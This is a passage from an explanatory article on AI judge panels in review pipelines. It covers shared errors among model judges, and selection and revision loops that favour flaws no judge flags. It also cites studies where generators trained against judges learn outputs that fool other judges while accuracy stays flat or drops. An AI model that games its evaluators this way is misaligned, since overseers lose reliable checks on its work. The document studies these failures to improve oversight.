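| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last column is a slightly unfair comparison, because an operator would need labelled cases to know in advance which judge is best. The shortfall against independent voting is large on every task. On MNLI, three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, and ten levels explained 13.5%. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so an item that is easy for people but that every model gets wrong counts as a shared error rather than a difficult item. The distinction hardly matters to an operator, since the panel approves the same flaws either way.

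All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

Disagreement was still a useful signal. The majority was wrong on 37% of the 681 items on which the panel disagreed. Sending all 681 to a perfect reviewer would have corrected about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, though the reviewer would have had to read two thirds of all the items.

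All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On 29 of these, they chose the same wrong label, so a disagreement rule would have missed the error. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, and the rule would have sent those items to a person.

These figures probably exaggerate how often judges share errors on ordinary work. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most. That third contained 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, while the third with the least disagreement contained five. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" label for the 51 items. Many of these items are more like the clinic's choice between one chaotic morning and two weeks of double-checking than like a missed flaw.

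Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the three language tasks. That comparison favours people, because the human majority's answer counts as correct.

### Why average correlation cannot predict unanimous errors

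A panel unanimously approves a flawed output only if every judge misses the flaw. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often that happens.

The 200 flawed plans illustrate the proof. Suppose there is no blind spot, but the judges' misses overlap in pairs. Each of the three possible pairs misses 17.8 flaws that the third judge catches, and all three judges miss another 4.4. Each judge still misses 40 flaws (17.8 + 17.8 + 4.4), and any two judges still miss 22.2 together, as they did with the blind spot. The correlation is therefore still 0.44, and the panel is still equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. The panel also splits on the same number of flawed plans, 53.3, but it unanimously approves only 4.4 instead of 20.2.

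An operator who knows only the effective number therefore can't tell which of these panels is in use. Chen argues for directly measuring the all-wrong rate, β, which is the share of cases on which every model in a pool is wrong. A system that always selects one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right at most 1 − β of the time. The table shows Chen's measurements of β on several sets of questions, with 95% confidence intervals.

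| Questions | All models wrong | β |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open-ended mathematics, 67 models | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| competitive programming, 18 models | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science, multiple choice, 52 models | 0 of 130 | 0% (at most about 3%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, less than half the actual rate. When Chen drew smaller pools from the same 67 models, the prediction was accurate for two models and got steadily worse as the pool grew. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, because adding models makes independent errors less likely to coincide but does not shrink the blind spot.

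The MATH-500 rate may be too high, however. The best single model scored only 83.6% on these questions, although leading models had been scoring above 95% on MATH-500 since 2025. Some of the 17 failures may come from automatic answer matching or mistakes in the answer key.

The two GPQA results come from the same questions in different formats. In multiple choice, a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about one in three million. A rate of zero in such a large pool therefore doesn't mean that a panel of three or four would be safe.

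*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a more realistic panel of four models from different families. All four gave the same wrong answer on six of 198 GPQA problems. On inspection, four of those six were genuine shared errors, or 2% of the 198 problems. In each of the four, the models relied on the same mistaken convention or rule of thumb, as in a chemistry problem about the enthalpy of formation. On 530 mathematics problems, the panel was never unanimously wrong.

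Chen's 5.2% is compatible with this zero because evaluators can all be wrong on an open-ended problem without giving the same answer, and calculation errors tend to produce different answers. A rule that sends disagreements to human review catches those cases, so the all-wrong rate overstates how often the rule fails on this kind of work.

### Being wrong together and approving the same flaw

In nearly all of these tests, the models answered questions themselves, whereas a judge in a review pipeline decides whether to approve another model's answer. Models that err on the same items in one of these tasks may not do so in the other.

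Suppose the clinic's plan states how many records should exist after the move, and the three judges give three different wrong totals when asked to calculate the number themselves. At most one of those totals can match the plan's, so a judge that compares the plan with its own answer will usually object. Judges can also answer correctly themselves and still miss a flaw in the plan. Each might write a good backup procedure if asked, but all three might overlook that this plan makes its backup after deleting the old records. They would then approve the flawed step unanimously, even though their all-wrong rate on backup questions would be zero.

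*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two quantities that a single correlation would combine. Joint failure is how often both models are wrong among the questions that at least one gets wrong. Error agreement is how often their answers match when both are wrong. Error agreement is usually more relevant to approval, because a judge that reaches the same wrong answer as the generator has no basis for rejecting it.

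Models that get a question wrong can tend to choose the same wrong answer, even when it is rare for every model to be wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* All 15 were wrong on only five questions, of which one depended on a document the models hadn't been given, one was ambiguous and one involved contested doctrine. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is coincidence, because each question had only three wrong options. Still, most judges that don't know the right answer would approve a candidate that gives the popular wrong one, and three judges drawn from the 15 could easily all approve it.

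*JuryProbe* (2026) studies approval directly by testing whether judges miss the same errors. It gives them factual claims that contain deliberately introduced errors, with no reference text. This is much closer to what happens in a pipeline, but the choice of errors matters. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* argues that tests should use the generator's own mistakes, because a judge can catch random errors well and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. Selecting the best-scoring plan from many candidates, which the next section examines, can make those mistakes even more common among the plans that pass.

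### Three judges and 1,000 proofs

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested judges on mistakes the experimenter hadn't planted. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 proofs of problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each judge saw the problem, a correct solution and the proof to be graded. An expert had already graded each proof from 0 to 7. Grayzel counted a 6 or 7 as a pass, so 341 proofs passed and 659 failed.

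All three judges passed 310 proofs, but the human grader had failed 45 of those, or about one in seven. The rates Grayzel reports for each judge also let us calculate what independent errors would have produced. The last column gives the factor by which an approval multiplies the odds that a proof deserves to pass.

| Approved by | Failed proofs approved | Passing proofs approved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
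| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 (9.6%) | 277 (81%) | 8.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 (18.2%) | 303 (89%) | 4.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 (27.8%) | 325 (95%) | 3.4 |
| all three, if errors were independent | 3 (0.5%) | 235 (69%) | 142 |
| all three, observed | 45 (6.8%) | 265 (78%) | 11 |

The three judges unanimously approved 14 times as many failed proofs as they would have if their errors were independent. Of the 63 failed proofs that the strictest judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, approved, the other two both approved 45. Unanimous approval was therefore only slightly better evidence that a proof was correct than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's approval alone. Requiring Gemma-4-31B's approval in addition to the other two judges' changed the verdict on just one proof in 1,000.

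Not all of the 45 are clear mistakes by the judges. The human grader gave 32 of them a 4 or 5, meaning a largely correct proof with a gap. The instructions allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 and 7, so the judges had to rate such a proof as either nearly worthless or nearly perfect. The human grader gave the other 13 a 3 or lower.

Grayzel also had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 25 of the 45 without seeing any earlier grades. It agreed with the judges on 10 and with the human on 15. If the same proportion held for all 45, about 27 would be real failures, still nine times the number expected if the judges' errors were independent. The sample is small, and GPT-5.5 may share some errors with the judges, which would make it agree with them too often. Many of the disputes were about technical grading questions, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

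A second test used 435 proofs from another benchmark, again with expert grades. All three judges passed 62 of the proofs, but the experts had failed seven of those 62, or about one in nine.

The one-in-seven figure doesn't carry over directly to other work, because two thirds of the proofs in the main test were failures. Where flaws are rarer, a smaller share of unanimous approvals would be wrong. The share of flawed candidates that were unanimously approved, 6.8%, is a better guide. If the clinic's three judges unanimously approved 6.8% of the 200 flawed plans, the pipeline would accept about 14 of them unread, or one in every 600 unanimous approvals. Fourteen is much closer to the 20 in the blind-spot example than to the 1.6 expected if the judges' errors were independent. The proof judges also had a correct solution to compare with each proof, while the clinic's judges would have nothing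 similar.

### Whether better models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer models, or models from different companies, make different mistakes. It used existing results from two public leaderboards. The one from Stanford's HELM project had answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and the one from Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to about 12,000.

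Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture.

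Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure called CAPA. CAPA corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, using the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. It also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are.

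Both studies link this similarity to more lenient judging. Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models. Judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

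Faulty answer keys could explain the apparent convergence. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one, and the benchmark will record a shared error. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. The remaining real errors may also come from harder questions with one especially tempting wrong option. However, evidence from a different task suggests that faulty answer keys are not the main cause. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors on the same items had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing them hardly changed the shared errors.

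Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues mostly studied models released before 2025, but Rao and Callison-Burch tested more recent judges. Cheaper language models repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by JEV, a model that returns only probabilities, and more expensive language models from the same three vendors repeated 95%. For Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns only probabilities, the cheaper language models repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors and the more expensive ones repeated 80%, compared with about 48% expected if errors were independent. On learner essays, though, the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than independence would predict, so a judge of a different design can sometimes make different errors.

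Choosing judges from different companies reduces their shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Taking only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number to 1.93. The small models that made numerical estimates showed no clear family effect.

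Votes from different models are still better than repeated votes from one model. Chen compared three answers from the best single model with one answer each from three different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models, and the different models' majority vote was right about 2.7 percentage points more often. The advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on MATH-500.

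Current models also fail on different questions more often than talk of convergence might suggest. On MATH-500, some other model in Chen's pool correctly answered about two thirds of the questions that the best model got wrong. On multiple-choice GPQA, at least one model answered each question correctly. Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of their 15 models was right on 98.4% of their legal questions, although a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. So when the best model or the majority is wrong, often at least one other model disagrees. A vote discards that disagreement, but an escalation rule can use it to trigger human review.

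Better models can share a larger fraction of their errors and still produce fewer shared errors, because they make fewer errors overall. Suppose two older judges each miss 20% of the flaws in some category, half of them for the same reason, and two newer judges each miss 5%, four fifths of them for the same reason. The share of flaws that both judges miss for the same reason falls from 10% to 4%. But a third judge of the same kind would probably repeat most of the newer judges' misses, so adding one would catch a smaller fraction of them than it would with the older judges.

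## How selection for approval produces flaws that no evaluator flags

In the blind-spot example, if the generator writes one plan per task, 20 of every 10,000 plans have a flaw that all three judges miss. Many systems instead write several candidates per task and submit the one the panel scores highest. If the flaw also makes a plan look better to the judges, choosing by score can make the flaw many times more common among accepted plans.

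Suppose the generator, by chance, leaves a slow comparison of the old and new databases out of one in 500 plans for moving the clinic's records. These plans are shorter and are scheduled to finish sooner, so every judge scores them a little higher. Because the system keeps whatever scores highest, such plans can win without anyone intending it and without the generator having any information about the judges.

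*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case like this, in which an automatic optimiser used a judge's score as its reward. Nothing in the record of changes pointed the optimiser to the judge's sensitivity to keywords, but the results still converged on those keywords because imitating the right vocabulary was an easier way to raise the score than doing precise work.

### Choosing the highest score among many candidates

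The search budget, K, is the number of candidates from which the system picks the best. If each candidate has a 0.2% chance of the hidden flaw, the chance that at least one of K candidates has it is 1 − 0.998^K. The table also gives the share of submitted plans with the flaw, assuming that the scores for each task follow a normal distribution and that the flaw raises the panel's score by a modest one standard deviation.

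| Candidates per task (K) | At least one has the flaw | Submitted plan has it, with a modest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 3.2% |

If the flaw raises a plan's score enough to beat every candidate without it, the middle column also shows the share of submitted plans with the flaw. Over 10,000 tasks with 16 candidates each, the clinic would then accept about 315 plans with the flaw instead of 20. With the modest advantage, it would accept about 80.

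Escalations can fall at the same time. In this example, all three judges approve a single plan 84% of the time, so 16% of plans draw at least one objection. If the generator writes four plans per task and the judges' approvals of them are independent, the chance that none gets unanimous approval is about 0.16⁴, or six in 10,000. Reviewers would then receive at most six disputed plans per 10,000 tasks, down from 1,450. The real fall would be smaller, because some tasks draw objections however the plan is written. But an operator who saw the queue shrink could easily conclude that the generator had improved, even though the plans were no safer and perhaps worse.

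Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of selection on computer programs. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote and judged 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and hidden tests checked whether they worked. With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, and 27% of them all worked. When the system submitted the judge's highest-rated program of the 16, the judge approved about 88%, but only 29% worked. No training took place, so selection alone widened the gap between approval and correctness from 20 percentage points to 59.

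A panel is harder to satisfy than one judge. In the same study, three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate that independent errors would produce. If each wrong program independently had a 16.4% chance of unanimous acceptance, a generator that wrote 16 wrong programs for one problem would get at least one past all three judges 94% of the time. Acceptances probably cluster on particular problems, which would make the true figure lower.

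### Quality, shared error and individual error

To analyse what selection rewards, Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's score for a candidate into parts:

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

Each judge's error has a shared part, which is the same for every judge, and an individual part, which differs between judges. A judge may also score all the candidates for a task too high or too low by the same amount, but that doesn't affect which one wins.

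Suppose a plan deserves a 6, but all four judges overrate it by 2 points because it is short. Their individual errors are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, so their scores are 8.5, 8, 8 and 7.5. Without the shared error, the scores would be 6.5, 6, 6 and 5.5, which are just as far apart. Subtracting one judge's score from another's removes both the true quality and the shared error, so any measure of disagreement depends only on the individual errors.

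The average behaves differently. Individual errors partly cancel when the system averages the scores, while the shared error remains in full. For J judges, with shared and individual errors that are independent of one another:

variance of the panel's average error = shared variance + individual variance / J

average disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores. Judges whose individual errors are large but nearly cancel will often disagree, though their average score is accurate. Judges with small individual errors can still agree on a wrong score if they share a large error.

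### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

An operator might hope to estimate the shared error with better statistics, perhaps from the pattern of scores over thousands of plans. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further information or assumptions. The argument is short:

1. Take any set of scores, with some true quality and shared error behind each one.
2. For each candidate, choose any number h, as long as these numbers average zero over all the candidates.
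3. Imagine that the candidate's true quality is higher by h and its shared error lower by h.
4. The two changes cancel, so every judge gives exactly the same score as before.
5. Disagreement, correlation and every other statistic that depends only on the scores are therefore the same too.

Suppose every judge gives plan A a 9 and plan B a 7. These scores could be right, or A could deserve a 6 and B a 10, with every judge making the same errors. The panel picks A either way, and in the second case A is the much worse plan.

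The proof leaves two ways to detect an error that the whole panel shares. One is to assume something about the structure of the errors, such as a statistical model of what the judges have in common, but the conclusions are only as good as the assumption. The other is to use an external reference, such as the result of an executable test or an expert's verdict. A separate AI judge kept outside the panel is a weaker substitute because it also makes errors. When an operator subtracts its score from each panel member's score, its error appears in every difference and cannot be distinguished from an error the panel shares.

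### How far the winning score can overstate quality

Selection favours candidates with positive errors, so the winner's score tends to be too high. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on the average overstatement:

average overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

Here log is the natural logarithm and v is the variance of the panel's average error, provided that large errors are no more frequent than a normal distribution with that variance would allow. The limit leaves out any leniency that applies equally to all candidates. The derivation considers the largest error among the K candidates, since the winner's error can't exceed it:

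1. For any positive number λ, e^(λ × largest error) is less than the sum of e^(λ × error) over all K candidates.
2. Under the assumption about large errors, each term in that sum averages at most e^(λ²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
4. This expression is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K).

The loss of true quality, compared with the best candidate available, averages at most twice as much.

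The table applies the formulas to four judges and 32 candidates. Each judge's error has a variance of 1, so a typical error is about a point. The last column gives the expected overstatement when the errors and the candidates' true quality are both normally distributed with that variance.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Variance v | Average disagreement | Upper limit on overstatement | Expected overstatement |
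|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 2.08 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 2.53 | 1.4 |

When the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, disagreement falls by four fifths and the expected overstatement rises by about a third. A fixed disagreement threshold would send far fewer plans to reviewers just as the winning scores became less reliable. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of judges would lower the limit only from 2.53 to 2.50.

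Selection is still worthwhile under these assumptions, although the score exaggerates the improvement. The chosen candidate is truly better than a random one by 1.6 points at a correlation of 0.5 and by 1.5 points at 0.9, while the best of the 32 would be better by 2.1. The limit also grows slowly with the search budget, rising 41% as the number of candidates increases from 32 to 1,000.

That slow growth assumes large errors are rare enough, which is why it differs from the first table, where 1,000 candidates include the hidden flaw 86% of the time. Suppose the flaw adds five points to every judge's score. Because only 0.2% of plans have it, it raises the variance v only from 0.625 to 0.675 for the panel with a correlation of 0.5. With v at 0.675, the formula gives a limit of 3.1 points for 1,000 candidates. But flawed plans would win in about three tasks out of four, and the average overstatement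 would be about four points. As Afrin and Shihab warn, knowing the variance does not establish that large errors are rare enough for the limit to hold.

### Tests of the limit

Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and search budget with normally distributed errors, and the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit. This confirms the arithmetic but can't show whether real judges' errors follow the assumed distribution.

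The paper's best test with real models used five reward models as judges and a generator with 360 million parameters, which wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. The test compared all 31 panels that the five judges can form. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of problems on which the panel chose a correct answer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced overstatement. But with 32 answers to choose from, averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct one on only 10% of the 120 test problems, although 37% of those problems had at least one correct answer. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not beat the plain average by a statistically clear margin.

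A separate comparison used two small generators and a held-out reward model as the standard of quality. Going from one judge to four cut the overstatement by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other, but it cut the loss of quality relative to the best candidate by only 10% and 16%. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The comparison changed which judges were used as well as how many, so it can't isolate the effect of panel size. Still, it suggests that a larger panel can make scores less inflated without selecting much better candidates.

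Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that doesn't assume normal tails and requires only scores within a fixed range and two suitable anchors. With 80 pairs of answers for estimating the variance, it was useless in all 855 cases they examined, because the margin for sampling error was so wide that the guarantee allowed the worst possible result on the scale. A useful guarantee would have required about 100,000 pairs. All the generators were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the main test used one on a task where only about 3% of its answers were correct. The results may not carry over to a strong generator that rarely makes mistakes.

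### What reward-model ensembles showed

Researchers had already tried using panels to guard against this problem when training language models with reward models. Optimising against one reward model often improves true quality at first, then makes it worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is usually called overoptimisation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They used a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, true quality never declined under the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty. The plain mean did not prevent a decline when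 25% of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself, the lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

These results support using disagreement as a warning sign. However, the experiments used the same artificial ground truth to label the training data and to score the outcome, so any tendency it had to favor, say, long answers counted as correct. In a real panel of evaluators, a shared tendency like that can be an error.

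Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used people's preferences as training data. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. They used the largest of these to pick the best of 64 summaries. According to a larger reward model, a single reward model's picks beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members didn't, so separate pretraining clearly made the ensemble more useful.

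Training against an ensemble of five evaluators did not remove the flaws that all five rewarded. After training, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and dropped numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims can contain fewer errors.

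Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as training moved the generator's outputs away from familiar data, especially if the reward models had been pretrained separately. Disagreement therefore revealed some of the damage. They suggest that it didn't reveal the rest because ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but poorly on outputs far from their training data. On those outputs, all the members can extend the same pattern wrongly. For example, if people slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, every member may give a very high score to a summary far longer than any in that data.

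The more recent *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when adding reward models to an ensemble helps. It considers reward models drawn independently from the same training process, and a generator trained as well as possible on their average score. As the number of reward models n grows, the generator's true performance approaches what it would be with the average of infinitely many such models. The upper limit on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n or faster, so quadrupling the number of models at least halves it. If the models' errors average zero on every output, the generator approaches one trained on true quality. But adding models doesn't remove a bias that the training process gives to all of them, and a larger ensemble then only makes the generator more reliably approach one trained on biased scores.

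### Revising until no judge objects

A pipeline can select for approval without generating hundreds of candidates. A common design sends the judges' objections back to the generator, which revises the plan and resubmits it until every judge approves. This is often what an operator wants, because many objections point to real faults that the revision fixes. The risk is that a revision removes what prompted the objection without fixing the fault.

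In the original example with independent errors, 198 of the 200 flawed plans drew at least one objection. Suppose the generator revises all of these until the panel approves them unanimously. It fixes the flaw in 80% of them (a figure invented for illustration), and in the other 20% it changes only the passage that a judge had noticed. About 40 flawed plans then gain unanimous approval through revision, in addition to the 1.6 that had it from the start, and none of them reaches a human reviewer. A single judge with no revision would have accepted 40, so the revision loop eliminates the advantage of having three judges.

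The loop also saves 1,490 reviews, worth about $14,900 at $10 each. If an accepted flaw costs $2,000, that saving justifies the extra accepted flaws only if revisions fix more than 96% of the flawed plans. The operator can't learn the fix rate from the judges, since they eventually approve every plan.

The search limit offers little reassurance here. Afrin and Shihab extend it to candidates that depend on earlier scores, but only if, given everything that has happened so far, the panel's errors still average zero and large errors remain as rare as before. Errors on a plan rewritten to satisfy three particular judges are unlikely to meet that condition.

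Experiments with AI reviewers of scientific papers show how hard it is to tell whether a revision fixed a flaw or hid it. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a language model edited papers through ten rounds of AI review and was told not to make profound changes to the content. Afterwards 36% of the papers scored higher, 42% scored the same and 22% scored lower, so repeated revision doesn't reliably raise a score. The limit on changes suggests that much of the improvement was in presentation. But clearer presentation can be a real improvement, and *Review Arcade* doesn't establish how much of the gain came from gaming the reviewer.

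*LLM-REVal* (2025) took human-written papers that all three of its AI reviewers had scored below 6, revised them using the AI's advice and had them scored again. The scores rose. Two annotators compared 22 pairs of original and revised papers to see whether the revisions dealt with the issues raised, and their findings were consistent with the higher scores. However, part of the rise may be a statistical effect, because papers selected for low scores probably include some that scored low by chance, and these would tend to score higher in a second review even without changes.

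The same study found that AI reviewers may give lower scores to papers that mainly expose failures, risks or limitations, even when experts rate them as highly as other papers. If AI judges of plans shared that tendency, they could object to a plan because it listed its own risks, and deleting the list would remove the objections. An operator can keep some of the lost information by storing the votes on the first draft and applying the escalation rule to those votes.

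### Training the generator on approvals

An operator can train the generator on approved plans or use the panel's score directly as a reward. Either choice carries the effect of selection into every later task. In the setting that Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse, the best possible trained generator gives each output its original probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from the original model, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

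Suppose the flaw that 0.2% of plans have adds two points to every judge's score, and that plans with and without it otherwise score alike. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds that a plan has the flaw by e² ≈ 7.4, and the share of plans with the flaw rises to 1.5%. With λ = 0.5 it rises to 9.9%, and with λ = 0.25 to 86%.

In the same analysis, picking the best of many responses came closer than three training methods did to the highest score attainable for a given departure from the original model, on both summarisation and safety tasks. Selection alone can therefore optimise against a panel just as strongly as training can, though near the upper end it took almost 10,000 responses per prompt.

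Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics, using a single AI judge's verdict as the reward. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table gives results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 problems not used in training.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
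|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

In all 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points at any stage of training. To test whether the judge was responsible, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then improved by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains its lack of progress. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with this reward, but that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell so far under the weaker judges.

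The accepted mistakes looked ordinary. One solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge that checks whether the reasoning is plausible can easily miss this kind of error.

A second judge's ability to catch an error seems to depend on which judge the model was trained against. Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that Qwen judges had accepted. Answers produced by training against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled it, while those produced against the two stronger ones sometimes did. A panel with both Qwen and Llama judges would therefore have disagreed about many of these answers. The better Qwen judges took longer to fool, but the errors that got past them were harder for the Llama judge to spot.

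Zhou found more transfer from one judge to others. A model wrote answers to mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those preferences. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of three judges from different model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) then scored the wrong answers. The panel unanimously accepted 44% of them before training and 65% after, averaged over three runs. In the mildest run, the figure after training was 55%. The panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers unanimously in that run, including 117 on problems where none of the three judges had accepted the earlier answer.

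Training directly on the panel's unanimous approval raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, again with no change in accuracy. A larger Qwen judge not used in the training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%, so adding it to the panel afterwards would have restored little disagreement. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that models trained against one judge can learn to produce outputs that deceive other judges.

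These accuracy levels are unusually low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The approval rate can exceed the accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, so approval can be inflated much more when the generator is weak. When the model could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only nine percentage points. There was no inflation on a test of factual questions, and with a Gemma model as generator, inflation appeared in three of five training runs. The clinic's generator writes sound plans 98% of the time, so its approval rate could be inflated by at most two percentage points, which correspond to the 200 flawed plans the panel is meant to catch.

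Flaws that win approval on many tasks are the most likely to grow. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training against automatic verifiers and found that it amplified wrongly accepted behaviour when many prompts shared it, and suppressed it when only a few did. Each training step changes parameters that affect all prompts, so when a habit wins approval on thousands of tasks, all of them reinforce it. In the clinic's case, a tendency to omit the final comparison from every plan would spread more easily than a strange error in one type of database.

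### Retraining judges only on disputed cases

One way to try to reduce selection for flaws that no evaluator flags is to retrain the judges on human verdicts on disputed plans. These verdicts are correct, or at least better than the panel's, so retraining on them can correct individual errors. But disputed plans are an unusual sample, and a judge that learns only from them can get worse at judging other plans.

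With the 10% blind spot, exactly one judge objects to about 1,330 of 10,000 plans, and only six of those plans are flawed, so the lone objector is wrong 99.6% of the time. Unless the operator gives extra weight to the few flawed plans, training on these labels will mostly teach the judges to object less. The review queue will shrink, and no judge will flag some of the flaws that one judge used to catch.

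Suppose the operator avoids that mistake and retraining works as intended. Four judges start with shared and individual variances of 0.5 each, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Retraining on reviewers' verdicts halves the individual variance but doesn't change the shared variance. Average disagreement falls by half, from 0.375 to 0.19, but the limit on overstatement with 32 candidates falls by only 5%, from 2.08 to 1.97. If the threshold stays the same, reviewers see fewer plans, and the next round of retraining has fewer labels.

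Direct evidence on this loop is scarce. In a related pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a generator, rather than the judges, on prompts chosen either for high disagreement or at random. The labels were the panel's own average scores, so any error the judges shared entered the training data under both methods. Across three pairs of runs, generators trained on high-disagreement prompts scored 0.023 higher with a separate judge (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). This result is too uncertain to show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps, and is consistent with the mixed results of earlier experiments that chose training data this way.

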